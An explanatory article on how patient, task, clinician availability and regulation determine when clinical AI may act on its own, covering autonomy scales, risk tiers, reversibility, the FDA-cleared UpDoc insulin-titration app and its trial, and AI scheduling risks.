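# How patient, task, clinician availability and regulation decide when clinical AI may act

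## What it means for a clinical AI to act

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform, prepare or carry out work in patient care or its administration. It reads scans, drafts visit notes, suggests doses, answers patients' messages and fills in insurance forms. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as purely supportive, with clinicians keeping all authority over clinical decisions. But decision-support software can now prepare orders ready to execute, communicate with patients and start multi-step workflows, according to Liu and Liu (2026) in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. Whether a system may do any of this in a given case depends on the patient, the task, whether a clinician can review in time, and what the law and the institution allow.

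An ordinary refill request shows the range of ways a clinical AI can act. A 58-year-old woman has taken the same dose of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for three years. Her tablets run out on Friday, and she requests more through her clinic's app.

In one clinic, the AI advises the doctor on a patient's request to renew a prescription. It reads the patient's record, reports that her last blood-pressure reading was in range and that her kidney and potassium test is fourteen months old, and suggests a one-month renewal with a new blood test. The doctor writes the prescription herself. In another clinic, the AI prepares the order by filling in the drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy, then leaves it in the doctor's queue for a signature. In a third, the AI checks the request against the clinic's criteria and sends the prescription to the pharmacy. The doctor may see it in a log the next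 day or may not see it at all.

The patient may collect the same tablets each time, but the clinics differ in who decided she should have them and whether anyone could have stopped a mistake before it reached the pharmacy.

### Action, permission and approval

An action is a step that changes something outside the AI system, such as an order, a prescription, a booking, a record entry or a message to a patient. An AI that only advises a doctor takes no action, since its recommendation changes nothing until the doctor acts on it. A message to a patient does count, although it consists only of words. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (programs that plan steps and use other software to carry them out), warns that recommendations can have consequential effects even when the system executes nothing. For example, a patient who reads that she should skip a dose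 may well skip it before any clinician has checked the advice.

Permission is what a system may do with a given action, for a given patient group, in a given place, and it is separate from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases its scale on "allowed" autonomy. *AI-GRACE* gives the most useful breakdown, in which deployment needs demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others. A model that handled every test renewal correctly would meet the technical condition but still have no permission to renew anything. Consent from the people affected is also needed where the rules require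 it.

The two most important ways to authorize an action are case-specific approval and delegation. In case-specific approval, a person gives informed agreement to this action for this patient before it takes effect, as when a doctor signs an order for lisinopril. A delegated action is one the system carries out under standing permission, without case-specific approval. Health care used delegation long before AI. For example, nurses give flu vaccines under a standing order without calling a doctor about each patient.

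*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents in general, makes the same observation about institutions, which often approve rules and leave the individual actions alone, and it gives the idea a formal shape. Let $A$ be the actions open to a system. The "delegation envelope" is the subset that passes four tests at once:

$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)\}$$

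The tests concern meaning ($\sigma$), evidence ($\epsilon$), procedure ($\pi$) and institutional authority ($\iota$). For a lisinopril renewal, they might require that the patient is asking for the same drug at the same dose, that the record holds a recent blood-pressure reading and blood test, that the software has checked for interactions, and that the clinic has delegated renewals of this kind. The system may act inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must hand the case to a person or do nothing outside it. Software often has to infer from free text whether a test holds, so the paper adds a probabilistic version, in which more severe actions require higher confidence that all four tests hold.

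### The levels A0 to A4

Liu and Liu grade clinical AI on five levels. The table uses their names for the levels, and its other columns apply the levels to the lisinopril request.

| Level | Name | What the AI does with the request | Who agrees to this prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the medication list, the last readings and the last blood test | The doctor, who writes it |
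| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a one-month renewal and a new test | The doctor, who writes it |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the prescription and holds it | The doctor, before release |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the prescription if the request meets set criteria | No one for this case; the clinic has agreed to the class |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages her blood pressure over months and adjusts treatment as readings arrive | No one for each change |

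A system's level depends on whether it has authority to execute and whether a person authorises the particular case. Liu and Liu also describe a system by its influence on the decision, how far ahead in time it reaches, and whether its scope can adapt, but these three properties do not affect its level. Because the scale measures authority, a system at a low level can still have a great deal of influence. If doctors in the advising clinic accept 98 of every 100 recommendations, the AI there all but makes the decisions, yet it stays at A1.

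A doctor decides at both A1 and A2, so the difference between them is easy to underrate. At A1 she receives advice and writes the prescription herself, which gives her some occasion to think about the dose and quantity as she enters them. At A2 the prescription is already prepared and she releases it with one click, so a wrong quantity goes through unless she notices it. Liu and Liu require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Read strictly, this excludes a good deal of ordinary practice. A prescription that goes out at five o'clock unless someone objects has not been explicitly approved. A doctor who releases forty renewals with one keystroke has not considered any of them individually. If the screen does not show that a blood test is overdue, her approval of even a single renewal is hardly informed.

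At A3, unlike A2, the system executes actions without "contemporaneous, case-specific authorization". A policy that a clinic signed in March therefore does not count as approval of a prescription in October. Nor does a clinician's review after the action has taken effect, though it may catch an error before the patient has taken most of the tablets. Utah's prescribing pilots, in which the state lets AI systems renew prescriptions, raise this question of approval. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, also treats drafting an order set for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. It adds that oversight matters most before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and least when it is a nominal final check. If a clinic's doctors sign everything unread, the clinic is nominally at A2 but takes on much of the risk of A3, without the written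 limits that deliberately choosing A3 would have required.

Liu and Liu present the scale in a viewpoint article. They apply it to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios to illustrate how to classify, and acknowledge that this does not establish that any system is reliable or that delegated action is safe. They call for independent studies of whether different people would assign the same level, whether the scheme is feasible, what burden it adds and how it affects care. They also do not think every system should move up the scale, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Rather few systems fit the upper levels. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, write that multistep action with limited human review is beyond most current deployments, which people still supervise, and that the standards for overseeing it are unclear.

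The labels also mean different things on different scales, so a vendor's claim that its product is "level 3" means little unless the vendor names the scale. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a scale from A0 to A4, in which A0 forbids even analysis and A4 allows an agent to pass authority down to other agents. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, A2 covers suggestions only and A3 covers multistep work under human supervision, so an "A3" system there may still wait for approval. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses three levels for medical agents. Feng and colleagues use five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

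### One product, several levels

Liu and Liu assign a level to each pairing of a task and an action within the workflow where the system is used, so a product has no level by itself.

The lisinopril software could operate at four levels at once. It shows the doctor the patient's readings (A0), recommends a new blood test (A1), drafts the prescription for signature (A2) and books the blood test by itself (A3). Calling the whole product A3 would suggest that it prescribes alone, and calling it A2 would hide that it books tests without approval. *AI-GRACE* likewise sets separate conditions for each action in a mixed workflow. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for AI agents in kidney care, calls for explicit thresholds for what an agent may do automatically, what a clinician must confirm and what the agent must escalate, or hand to a person because the system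 may not decide it. The automatic tasks include monitoring laboratory values and spotting missing tests.

The workflow matters as much as the task. Suppose two clinics install identical software to draft renewals. In one, a doctor signs each draft. The other has switched on a setting that releases drafts after two hours if nobody has touched them. The first clinic runs the software at A2 and the second at A3, a difference that inspecting the product alone would not reveal.

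Workflows can differ importantly even within one level. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* distinguishes a sequential arrangement, in which the clinician forms a view before seeing the AI's output, from a concurrent one, in which the clinician has the output from the start. Both would be classed as A1, but in the sequential arrangement the clinician makes at least one judgement that the AI has not influenced.

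Regulators have begun to assess clinical AI by the activities it would perform. In October 2026, Abu Dhabi's Department of Health published a framework for "AI clinician" systems, which would perform activities that otherwise need a licensed clinician. The framework assesses a system's competence in the specific clinical activities it would perform and requires stronger evidence for a wider scope, as the Global Times reported in *The Department of Health* (2026).

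### Operating conditions

Even a level attached to the right action, such as "A3 for renewing lisinopril," does not specify which patients it covers, what information the AI acts on, or at which clinic it applies.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) grades systems from L0, full human control, to L5, full autonomy within a restricted context. It places the decisive step at L3, where a system starts to execute tasks instead of only informing the dentist. The framework pairs the level with a "clinical operating domain", an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the conditions under which the car may drive itself. The dental version lists the setting, the patient category, the scope of the procedure, the imaging available, the contraindications and the time within which someone can still reverse the action.

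Shujaat's worked example is an implant system with two parts. One part outlines the anatomy on a scan and waits for the dentist to confirm it (L2). The other guides a robot along a drilling path the dentist has approved, and the dentist can interrupt at any moment (L3). The operating domain specifies the implant sites, validated imaging types, patient eligibility criteria, and safeguards that allow interruption before the irreversible drilling. Outside those limits, such as in a child with both milk and adult teeth, the dentist can no longer use the L3 label to judge whether the robot should proceed.

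The levels of the two scales do not correspond exactly. Dental L2 covers both advice and drafts that await approval, so it does not separate A1 from A2. The robot at L3 looks more like A2 than A3 on Liu and Liu's test, because the dentist approves the drilling plan for this particular patient. The dental scale gives more weight to who carries out the physical step, while Liu and Liu's gives more to who agreed to it. Shujaat describes the dental framework as conceptual, without empirical validation or formal consensus, so neither scale has better evidence behind it. The operating domain is the part worth borrowing, whichever scale one prefers.

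Liu and Liu's counterpart is an "automation scope of practice", which records a system's permissions and operating conditions. They add an "autonomy safety case", which ties that authority to evidence from the specific deployment and to the remaining risks. To make "A3" a claim that someone could check, the record for the renewal software might list these conditions: adults under 75, dose unchanged for a year, blood test within twelve months, not pregnant, no new kidney disease, and requests through this clinic's app only.

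Some evidence supports paying this much attention to conditions. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, cite analyses of radiology AI in which fewer than 6% of externally validated models kept their original performance. They also claim that validation in one combination of condition, setting, task and other factors provides minimal evidence about any other. That is probably too strong. Their scheme yields billions of combinations, and if no evidence carried over between similar ones, nobody could validate a system for general use or license a doctor. How far evidence carries over has to be tested and cannot be inferred from the number of combinations.

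### The four factors

Most operating conditions address one of four questions. The patient factor concerns whether the system may handle this patient. It might handle a stable adult taking lisinopril, but certainly not a woman taking it who has just become pregnant, because the drug can harm the fetus. The task factor concerns what the action changes and whether anyone can undo it before it does harm. Some schemes use these criteria to define risk tiers. Clinician availability concerns whether a suitable person can review the action in time to make a difference. The regulatory factor concerns who may allow the system to act under legal and institutional rules, and whether they have done so.

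No standard list of factors exists, and the sources divide the subject differently. The American Medical Association published a non-binding framework for agentic AI on 13 October 2026, which Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises under function, evidence and risk, authority and oversight, and accountability. The patient population falls under function, and evidence has a separate heading. Safavi-Naini and colleagues use eight dimensions. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in care, reports autonomy on four dimensions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow can run without input, and who keeps authority. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* uses only two, autonomy and impact, because tools at the same autonomy level can differ greatly in their consequences. Its example compares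 an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent for trial participants.

The four-way division is practical because the factors can change independently. The patient's kidney function may worsen while the clinic's rules stay the same, and the doctor who was free at noon may be in surgery at two. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more specific reason for separating the task from the reviewer: the system's designers choose whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. Requiring a person to sign the lisinopril order changes who answers for it and may catch an error, but a dose still can't be reversed once the patient has taken it.

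## The task: what an action does and whether it can be undone

Renewing a blood-pressure tablet and raising an insulin dose differ in nearly everything that should decide whether software may do them alone, though a clinic's AI policy might well class both as prescribing. Another month of the lisinopril a patient has taken for three years is unlikely to harm her within days. If a patient's long-acting insulin is mistakenly raised from 40 units to 60, he may have dangerously low blood sugar the same night. The insulin can't be removed once injected, and it keeps working for about a day.

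### Properties that bear on permission

The obvious property to consider is how severely a mistake could harm the patient. It makes sense to grade severity by a bad case rather than the usual one, because most wrong insulin doses cause nothing worse than shakiness or a high blood sugar reading, but a few cause seizures.

Reversibility and the time it takes to notice an error belong together, because nobody undoes an error they haven't noticed. An action is recoverable only if

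$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{undo}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

A prescription for 300 tablets instead of 30 usually passes this test, since the pharmacist sees the quantity at the counter and calls the clinic. An insulin injection fails it, because eating something sweet treats the low blood sugar but doesn't remove the insulin. Image reading can fail it too, even when the harm is slow. If software reports a scan with a small tumour as normal, correcting the report takes a minute and the tumour may take months to do harm. But if nobody looks at the scan again until the patient has symptoms, the error is found too late to prevent that harm.

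Tasks also differ in how closely a protocol determines the right answer. Medical societies publish rules for titrating basal insulin, the long-acting dose that covers the whole day, which means adjusting it in steps until blood sugar reaches its target. Two clinicians who apply the same rules to the same readings should arrive at the same dose, so a developer can test software against known answers. A clinician can also read the rules and agree to them beforehand. Both are harder when a patient has chest pain and three other diseases.

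The last property is how far one error spreads. A doctor who misremembers a threshold affects her own patients, but software with a wrong threshold repeats the mistake for everyone whose care uses that setting, and each case may look normal by itself.

A task can be risky on some of these properties and safe on others. Errors in insulin titration can cause severe harm that is hard to reverse, but titration follows a tight protocol, and an error may show up in the patient's next reading within a day.

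### The tiers R0 to R3

Sorting tasks into a few classes is quicker than examining every property. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, reviewed 223 studies and proposed four tiers of rising potential for patient harm:

- R0: administrative and operational work
- R1: information for patients
- R2: clinical decision support
- R3: direct intervention or time-critical action

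The survey matches the tiers to four grades of autonomy and suggests minimum controls for each grade. It labels the grades A0 to A3, but these labels don't correspond to Liu and Liu's levels. For example, a draft awaiting signature is A1 in the survey and A2 for Liu and Liu. The table below therefore gives only the names of the grades.

| Grade of autonomy | Risk tiers | Suggested minimum controls |
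|---|---|---|
| Suggest-only | R0–R2 | A person keeps responsibility for the decision; the output shows its uncertainty and evidence; the system filters and logs outputs |
| Draft-for-sign-off | R0–R2 | Explicit approval before use; a record of versions and edits; a checklist for high-impact drafts |
| Execute-with-gates | R1–R3 | Narrow access to tools; rule-based checks before each action; human authorization for high-risk actions; monitoring, with rollback where feasible |
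| Autonomous execution | R2–R3 | Predefined tasks and contexts only; real-time supervision with a stop mechanism; full logs; regular safety evaluation |

The survey pairs autonomous execution with the two highest tiers and leaves out R0, presumably to show where heavy controls become necessary. If the pairing were a list of permissions, software could treat patients alone but not book their appointments. The survey's text also supports the first reading, since the systems reviewed kept human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. Most of those systems, however, were tested outside clinical care. Xu and colleagues classed 103 studies as relying mainly on benchmark datasets, 38 as simulations, six as pilot deployments and six as prospective studies. The survey therefore has little evidence on what happens when a hospital removes the approval step.

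The tiers sort tasks by kind of work, but tasks of the same kind can have very different properties. A reminder to fast before a blood test and advice to skip tonight's insulin are both messages to a patient. The insulin advice is hard to place because it looks like R1, since a patient reads it, but it changes treatment as directly as an order would. R3 seems the safer choice. The tiers are good enough for a first sort, but someone still has to review the particular action.

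### Technical risk and clinical risk

Another study by the same group, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows what happens when reviewers grade software by its technical powers alone. Agent skills are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a general-purpose AI agent loads when a task matches their description. The study started with the 58,159 skills listed on a public platform, ClawHub, on 20 April 2026. A language model picked out those concerned with health care, and removing duplicates left 557.

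A second model, GPT-5.4, read each skill's main file and labelled the skill on several dimensions. The five autonomy levels are passive tool (L1), active assistant (L2), delegated executor (L3), supervised actor (L4) and autonomous agent (L5). A separate scale records whether the skill's output has no clinical impact or may inform, influence or drive a health decision.

| Clinical impact | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Total |
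|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives decisions | 0 | 23 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 56 |
| Influences decisions | 2 | 80 | 110 | 59 | 0 | 251 |
| Informs decisions | 15 | 17 | 27 | 7 | 0 | 66 |
| No clinical impact | 21 | 47 | 87 | 29 | 0 | 184 |
| Total | 38 | 167 | 244 | 107 | 1 | 557 |

L3 sounds like Liu and Liu's A3 but means something weaker. An L3 skill completes a bounded digital task, such as a summary or an assessment, without changing anything in the outside world. L2 is the most common level among skills that drive decisions, so the paper is slightly wrong to describe L3 as the most common in every row.

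That row matters most for deciding when AI may act. Of the 56 skills that drive decisions, 43 are at L3 or below. If a hospital reviewed only L4 and L5 skills, it would examine 108 skills. These would include 29 with no clinical impact and only 13 of the 56 that drive decisions.

Technical risk is no better as a filter. GPT-5.4 also scored each skill for the harm it could do to a computer system or its data, for instance by deleting files, spending money or running arbitrary code. It rated 177 skills Safe, 103 Privacy Risk, 269 Moderate Risk and 8 Critical Risk. At least 299 of the 307 skills that influence or drive decisions were therefore rated below Critical. For example, a skill that reads typed symptoms and replies that they sound like heartburn needs no access to files, payments or medical records. A security reviewer could reasonably approve it, even though its reply could lead someone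 having a heart attack to stay at home.

The single L5 skill is an emergency guardian, designed for users who may be unable to respond. It can carry out rescue steps that the user authorised beforehand: recording, broadcasting a location, alerting contacts and calling the emergency services. Its high autonomy is easier to defend than its L5 label might lead readers to expect, because asking an unconscious person for approval would defeat the purpose, and a false alarm does far less harm than a missed emergency.

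Only 163 of the 557 skills included a disclaimer or a statement of scope. An agent chooses a skill by matching its description, so if the author intended the skill for adults but didn't say so, little stops the agent from using it on a child.

The counts need some caution because they rest on a model's reading of what developers wrote, not on observation of the skills in use. Xu and colleagues report no figure for the model's agreement with human coders. Five contributors wrote a third of the collection, and the most popular healthcare skill had 230 installs. The study is better evidence that autonomy, technical risk and clinical impact do not always rise together than of how much risk patients currently face.

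### Reversibility and approval

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* places reversibility under agency, meaning what a system can perceive and affect, because reversibility depends on what the software tool does and how hard a rollback is in practice. A doctor's signature does not make an action easier to undo. The paper's two highest agency levels differ in how reversible the system's actions are. At L4, the system writes drafts, pending records and editable fields. At L5, it makes final submissions, updates to authoritative records or payments, which take considerable effort to undo, such as a formal cancellation or an appeal.

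Approval and reversibility should be assessed separately because they reduce expected harm in different ways. Expected harm is $p \times h$, where $p$ is the chance that an action is wrong and $h$ is the harm that remains after any correction. Approval can lower $p$, and reversibility lowers $h$. A specialist who checks an insulin dose properly may cut $p$ to a tenth of what it was, but one who signs without reading hardly changes it. In both cases, a wrong dose that gets through does as much harm as it would have without approval.

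Designers can sometimes change the action itself. In "write staging", the system writes to a provisional record and a separate step commits the entry, so a mistake can be discarded before then. "Tool fencing" limits what a tool will accept. For example, an ordering tool might reject any insulin dose above a set maximum. Because the check is in the tool, it works whatever the AI model produces. A hospital can stage an order or a record entry but not an injection, and staging also requires someone to review the order or entry before it is committed.

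Whether an action can be undone depends on its setting as well as on the action itself. In the paper's own example, a public office uses AI to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. The paper counts sending the email as reversible because the human recipients provide a natural check on errors. Nobody can unsend the email, and the recipient can only repair its consequences. She can do so because she knows her department's work, and little goes wrong while she forwards the document, although if it held someone's medical details, they have already been disclosed. A patient who receives the wrong insulin dose by message has no such advantage. A policy that lists "send message" as reversible in every setting will therefore misclassify some messages.

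### UpDoc: one job with several permissions

Insulin titration at home is a useful case because a product on the market divides it into parts. UpDoc is a prescription app from a Californian company of the same name. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a plan that a healthcare provider specifies. The summary excludes patients with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin.

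The clinician sets up the plan in a web portal. The patient types or speaks their blood sugar, doses taken, meals and symptoms into a phone app, which can also take readings from a connected glucose meter or a continuous sensor. Two services run behind the app, a Conversation Service (named the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm handles the dosing.

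The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, gives more detail. The table covers the job in order, from plan to dose.

| Task | Who or what does it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the insulin, starting and maximum doses, glucose target and adjustment rule | The clinician | Clinical judgement |
| Collecting readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms | Conversation, keypad or connected device | Logs symptoms but does not interpret or diagnose them |
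| Working out the next dose | Fixed rules | The clinician's plan, with a default cap of 20% on each change |
| Handling a symptom the plan does not list | Fixed rules | Locks the system and tells the patient to seek medical attention |
| Handling repeated dose decreases | Automated safeguards, then the clinician | The safeguards trigger a clinician's review |

The dose instruction is A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. The clinician agrees to the plan for this patient, but nobody approves the specific change from 40 units to 44 before the patient is told. Only the clinician chooses the insulin. The app must escalate the unlisted symptom and may not decide that a little dizziness is probably harmless.

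The limits on timing are sensible too. The plan can allow a dose increase every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but a decrease every day. Too much insulin can do harm within hours, whereas slightly too little usually does its damage slowly in type 2 diabetes, so a mistaken decrease is easier to recover from.

### What the clearance rested on

UpDoc went through FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. FDA classed the app as a drug dose calculator. Its predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also uses a plan entered by a clinician to calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes.

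The two products calculate doses similarly. Both limit how much a dose can change at once and allow daily decreases. They differ mostly in their inputs. Patients enter data into d-Nav by keypad or from a linked meter. UpDoc adds voice and chat, symptom logging, and the lock.

The company's summary of its submission lists software, cybersecurity and human factors testing, and states that "No clinical testing was performed." FDA accepted the human factors studies as showing that patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks safely, though its summary does not give the number of participants or the error rates. The predicate, d-Nav, was cleared on bench testing alone, according to Innolitics' *d-Nav System*. Neither clearance depended on patient outcomes. This is defensible for the dose calculation, because anyone can check the arithmetic against a protocol without enrolling a patient.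 It is harder to defend for the spoken conversation, which d-Nav does not have.

FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes the company may make later without a new submission. FDA's summary announces six categories and lists five, and the company's summary gives five:

- adjusting default values and clinical definitions, such as the default glucose target, the number of readings in an average or the maximum dose a clinician can configure
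- adding insulin products and updating their dosing ranges
- adding dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting or sliding scales, which set a dose by the current glucose reading
- improving the interface, for example with Spanish or Mandarin
- adding new ways to enter data, including voice commands and device syncing

Some of these changes could spread widely. A new default glucose target, for example, could affect every patient whose clinician leaves the default alone. The plan allows these changes only if the dosing logic remains deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose, and each modified version passes all of its tests. Data from alternative sources must also match manually entered values exactly. A tester can check this for a connected meter by comparing two numbers, but for a spoken reading must first establish what the patient said.

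### The company's "agentic" description

UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, six months after it was granted, describing it as the first for a software medical device that uses patient-facing large language models. It called the product an "agentic clinical AI platform". Its chief executive, Sharif Vakili, said clinicians would be able to deploy agents that complete tasks autonomously, as engineers now do with coding agents. In the announcement's example, no appointment is needed when a patient's blood sugar drifts out of range. The platform detects the trend, starts adjusting the insulin within physician-approved limits, triggers a follow-up test and documents everything in the medical record.

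FDA's documents support the part about insulin. The outputs they list are new doses, a few instructions (eat something sweet, check your blood sugar, contact your provider, seek medical attention) and logs. They do not list ordering a laboratory test or writing a note in the medical record. FDA's decision summary also does not use the term "language model".

One possible explanation is a second clearance. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, raised this possibility on the day of the announcement, because public records of new clearances often lag behind press releases. Steptoe treats the announcement as referring to the December clearance. If Steptoe is right, some of the advertised functions may not legally need clearance, but the December clearance is then no evidence that the platform orders tests safely.

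Vakili also gave a more modest account in *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, a Healthcare Innovation interview, where he said that the agent changes doses only within bounds he has set for that patient and that physicians still double-check the system. He also counted starting and stopping a medication among the tasks of clinical AI. Those tasks are quite different from changing an existing dose by 10%, because a protocol determines much less of the decision, and the cleared instructions follow a plan in which the clinician has already chosen the insulin.

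The app can fairly be called agentic because it follows a patient for weeks and changes doses without anyone approving each change. It does not choose the treatment or its goals, but a patient who finds it easy to talk to could well assume that it does.

### The Stanford titration trial

The announcement also mentions a "landmark clinical trial" led by the company's founders. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which ran at four Stanford primary care clinics between March 2021 and December 2022. It enrolled 32 English-speaking adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily basal insulin, and randomly assigned them to two groups of 16 for eight weeks.

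Patients in the intervention group received an Amazon smart speaker with custom software. Each patient's clinician first chose a titration protocol. Each day, the patient then told the speaker their insulin use and fasting blood sugar, and it told them their next dose, in a conversation of about two minutes. Patients in the control group received usual care from their clinicians, an online log and a speaker that reminded them to fill in the log.

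| Outcome at eight weeks | Voice software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients reaching the blood sugar goal | 13 of 16 (81%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Mean insulin adherence | 83% | 50% |
| Mean dose adjustments per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Mean change in fasting blood sugar | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

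Neither group had an episode of severe low or high blood sugar. The differences between the groups are large, probably because patients whose doses change every week reach the right dose sooner than patients who wait months for an appointment. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in patients reaching the goal runs from 21 to 91 percentage points, and Nayak and colleagues point out that the control group's worsening may have inflated the benefit. They did not compare voice with a typed app, so the trial cannot separate the effect of speaking from the effect of frequent dose adjustment.

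The trial is less closely related to the cleared product than the announcement suggests. The trial's software followed fixed rules and ran on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that it "wasn't UpDoc at that time". The trial is reasonable evidence for the model of care, in which a clinician approves a protocol and software applies it between visits, but it did not test a language model's ability to record a reading.

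It would also have been a poor test of that. All the data were self-reported except what the investigators found in medical records, and patients in the voice group reported theirs to the software. If the software had recorded a number incorrectly, the error would have entered both the dose calculation and the trial's results.

epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025) summarises a larger trial, of 149 hospital patients, in which an AI decision-support system was no worse than senior endocrinologists at titrating insulin. The result is encouraging about the choice of dose, but it too has little bearing on whether software can accurately collect readings from someone speaking at home.

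### Narrow tasks and wrong inputs

A narrow scope makes a task easier to test and its errors easier to bound, but it doesn't necessarily make the task safe. UpDoc is an attractive example for those who think clinical AI should advance through small, well-defined tasks. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) presents its narrow scope and preset clinical parameters as a sign of where FDA is heading.

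Suppose an insulin plan averages three fasting glucose readings and raises the dose by 10% when the average is above the target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL. A patient on 40 units has readings of 128, 126 and 115. The average is 123, so her dose should stay the same. But she says "one fifteen" and the app records 150. The average becomes 135 and, under the fixed rules, her dose rises to 44 units. The calculation is correct, but because of the wrong reading she now takes more insulin than her plan calls for.

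Four extra units would probably do her little harm. A misheard low reading is more worrying. If she says 62 and the app records 162, nothing prompts it to lower the dose or tell her to eat something sweet, and the false high counts towards an increase. She might also mention that she feels shaky, which should trigger the symptom rules. But if she reports that by voice too, the backup also depends on the app hearing her correctly, which it has just failed to do.

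The 20% cap limits the size of each change, but changes compound. Three increases of 20% take 40 units to 69, and a plan that allows an increase every three days could get there in about a week. The maximum dose the clinician sets is the firmer limit. Whether errors accumulate like this depends on their cause. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a speech system that regularly confuses "fifteen" and "fifty" in a particular accent would repeatedly raise the dose of every patient with that accent.

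Innolitics similarly argues that if fixed rules compute the dose, the model is unlikely to invent one, and the greater risk is that it extracts the wrong facts from the conversation or sends them to the wrong place. The public record of the clearance contains no error rate for spoken readings. It would be fair to compare that rate with the one for typed readings, since people mistype numbers too, although a typed reading stays on the screen where the patient can see it.

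Glucose readings sent directly from a device can't be misheard, though sensors make errors of their own. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) reports the clearance of an app that adjusts insulin for people with type 2 diabetes using readings from a continuous glucose sensor. UpDoc accepts sensor and meter readings as well as spoken ones, so a clinic could set different permissions for each. It might let the app raise a dose based on readings from a connected meter, but require the patient to confirm a spoken reading on screen before it counts towards an increase. The app could lower a dose based on either kind of reading without this confirmation.

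Other tasks are harder to check. In September 2026, the US government's health research agency ARPA-H selected the company for an award of up to $9.2 million to build an autonomous agent for heart failure (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). Connected scales can supply a patient's weight. But doctors who treat heart failure also rely on how breathless the patient is and whether she can still manage the stairs, and much of that information can come only from the conversation with her.

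## Administrative work: bookings, messages, records and insurance approvals

Hospitals often automate administrative work first because they expect mistakes in it to waste time or money but not harm patients. The survey by Xu and colleagues puts this work in R0, its lowest tier of potential harm. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) found broad agreement with this approach among people who work on healthcare AI. One of them, a doctoral student, said start-ups focus on tasks such as billing and insurance approvals because mistakes there do little harm.

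The study is good evidence of how people in the field reason, but it can't show that they are right. Its 20 participants, all in the United States, build, install or use clinical AI. The researchers interviewed them by video for 45 to 60 minutes between August and December 2025. They analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, which draws its categories from what people said instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand. They found some participants through referrals, and the listed roles include no insurers or patients.

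The rule works for many office tasks. Software that sends parking directions or copies a policy number from an insurance card will rarely hurt anyone, but other tasks in the same office can easily hurt people.

### Scheduling

Kelly, a doctor and chief medical officer of the software company Imprivata, describes an imagined case. A doctor refers a patient with a newly swollen leg for an ultrasound, and an AI agent books the scan for the following week. The swelling comes from a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. Before the appointment, the clot travels to her lungs, and she ends up in intensive care.

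Anyone can move a booking in a minute, but somebody must first notice that the date is wrong, and nobody has much reason to look at the appointment again until the day arrives.

A human scheduler could make the same mistake if the order said only "leg ultrasound", but an experienced one might ask when the swelling started and call the clinic on hearing "yesterday". An agent needs the latest safe date for the scan. If the doctor puts it in the order, the agent can book any earlier slot without asking anyone. A person should take over if the order has no date, if the patient mentions a new symptom, or if every slot before the date is full. The last condition is easy to forget because software that looks for the next free slot will always find one, even if it is eight days away.

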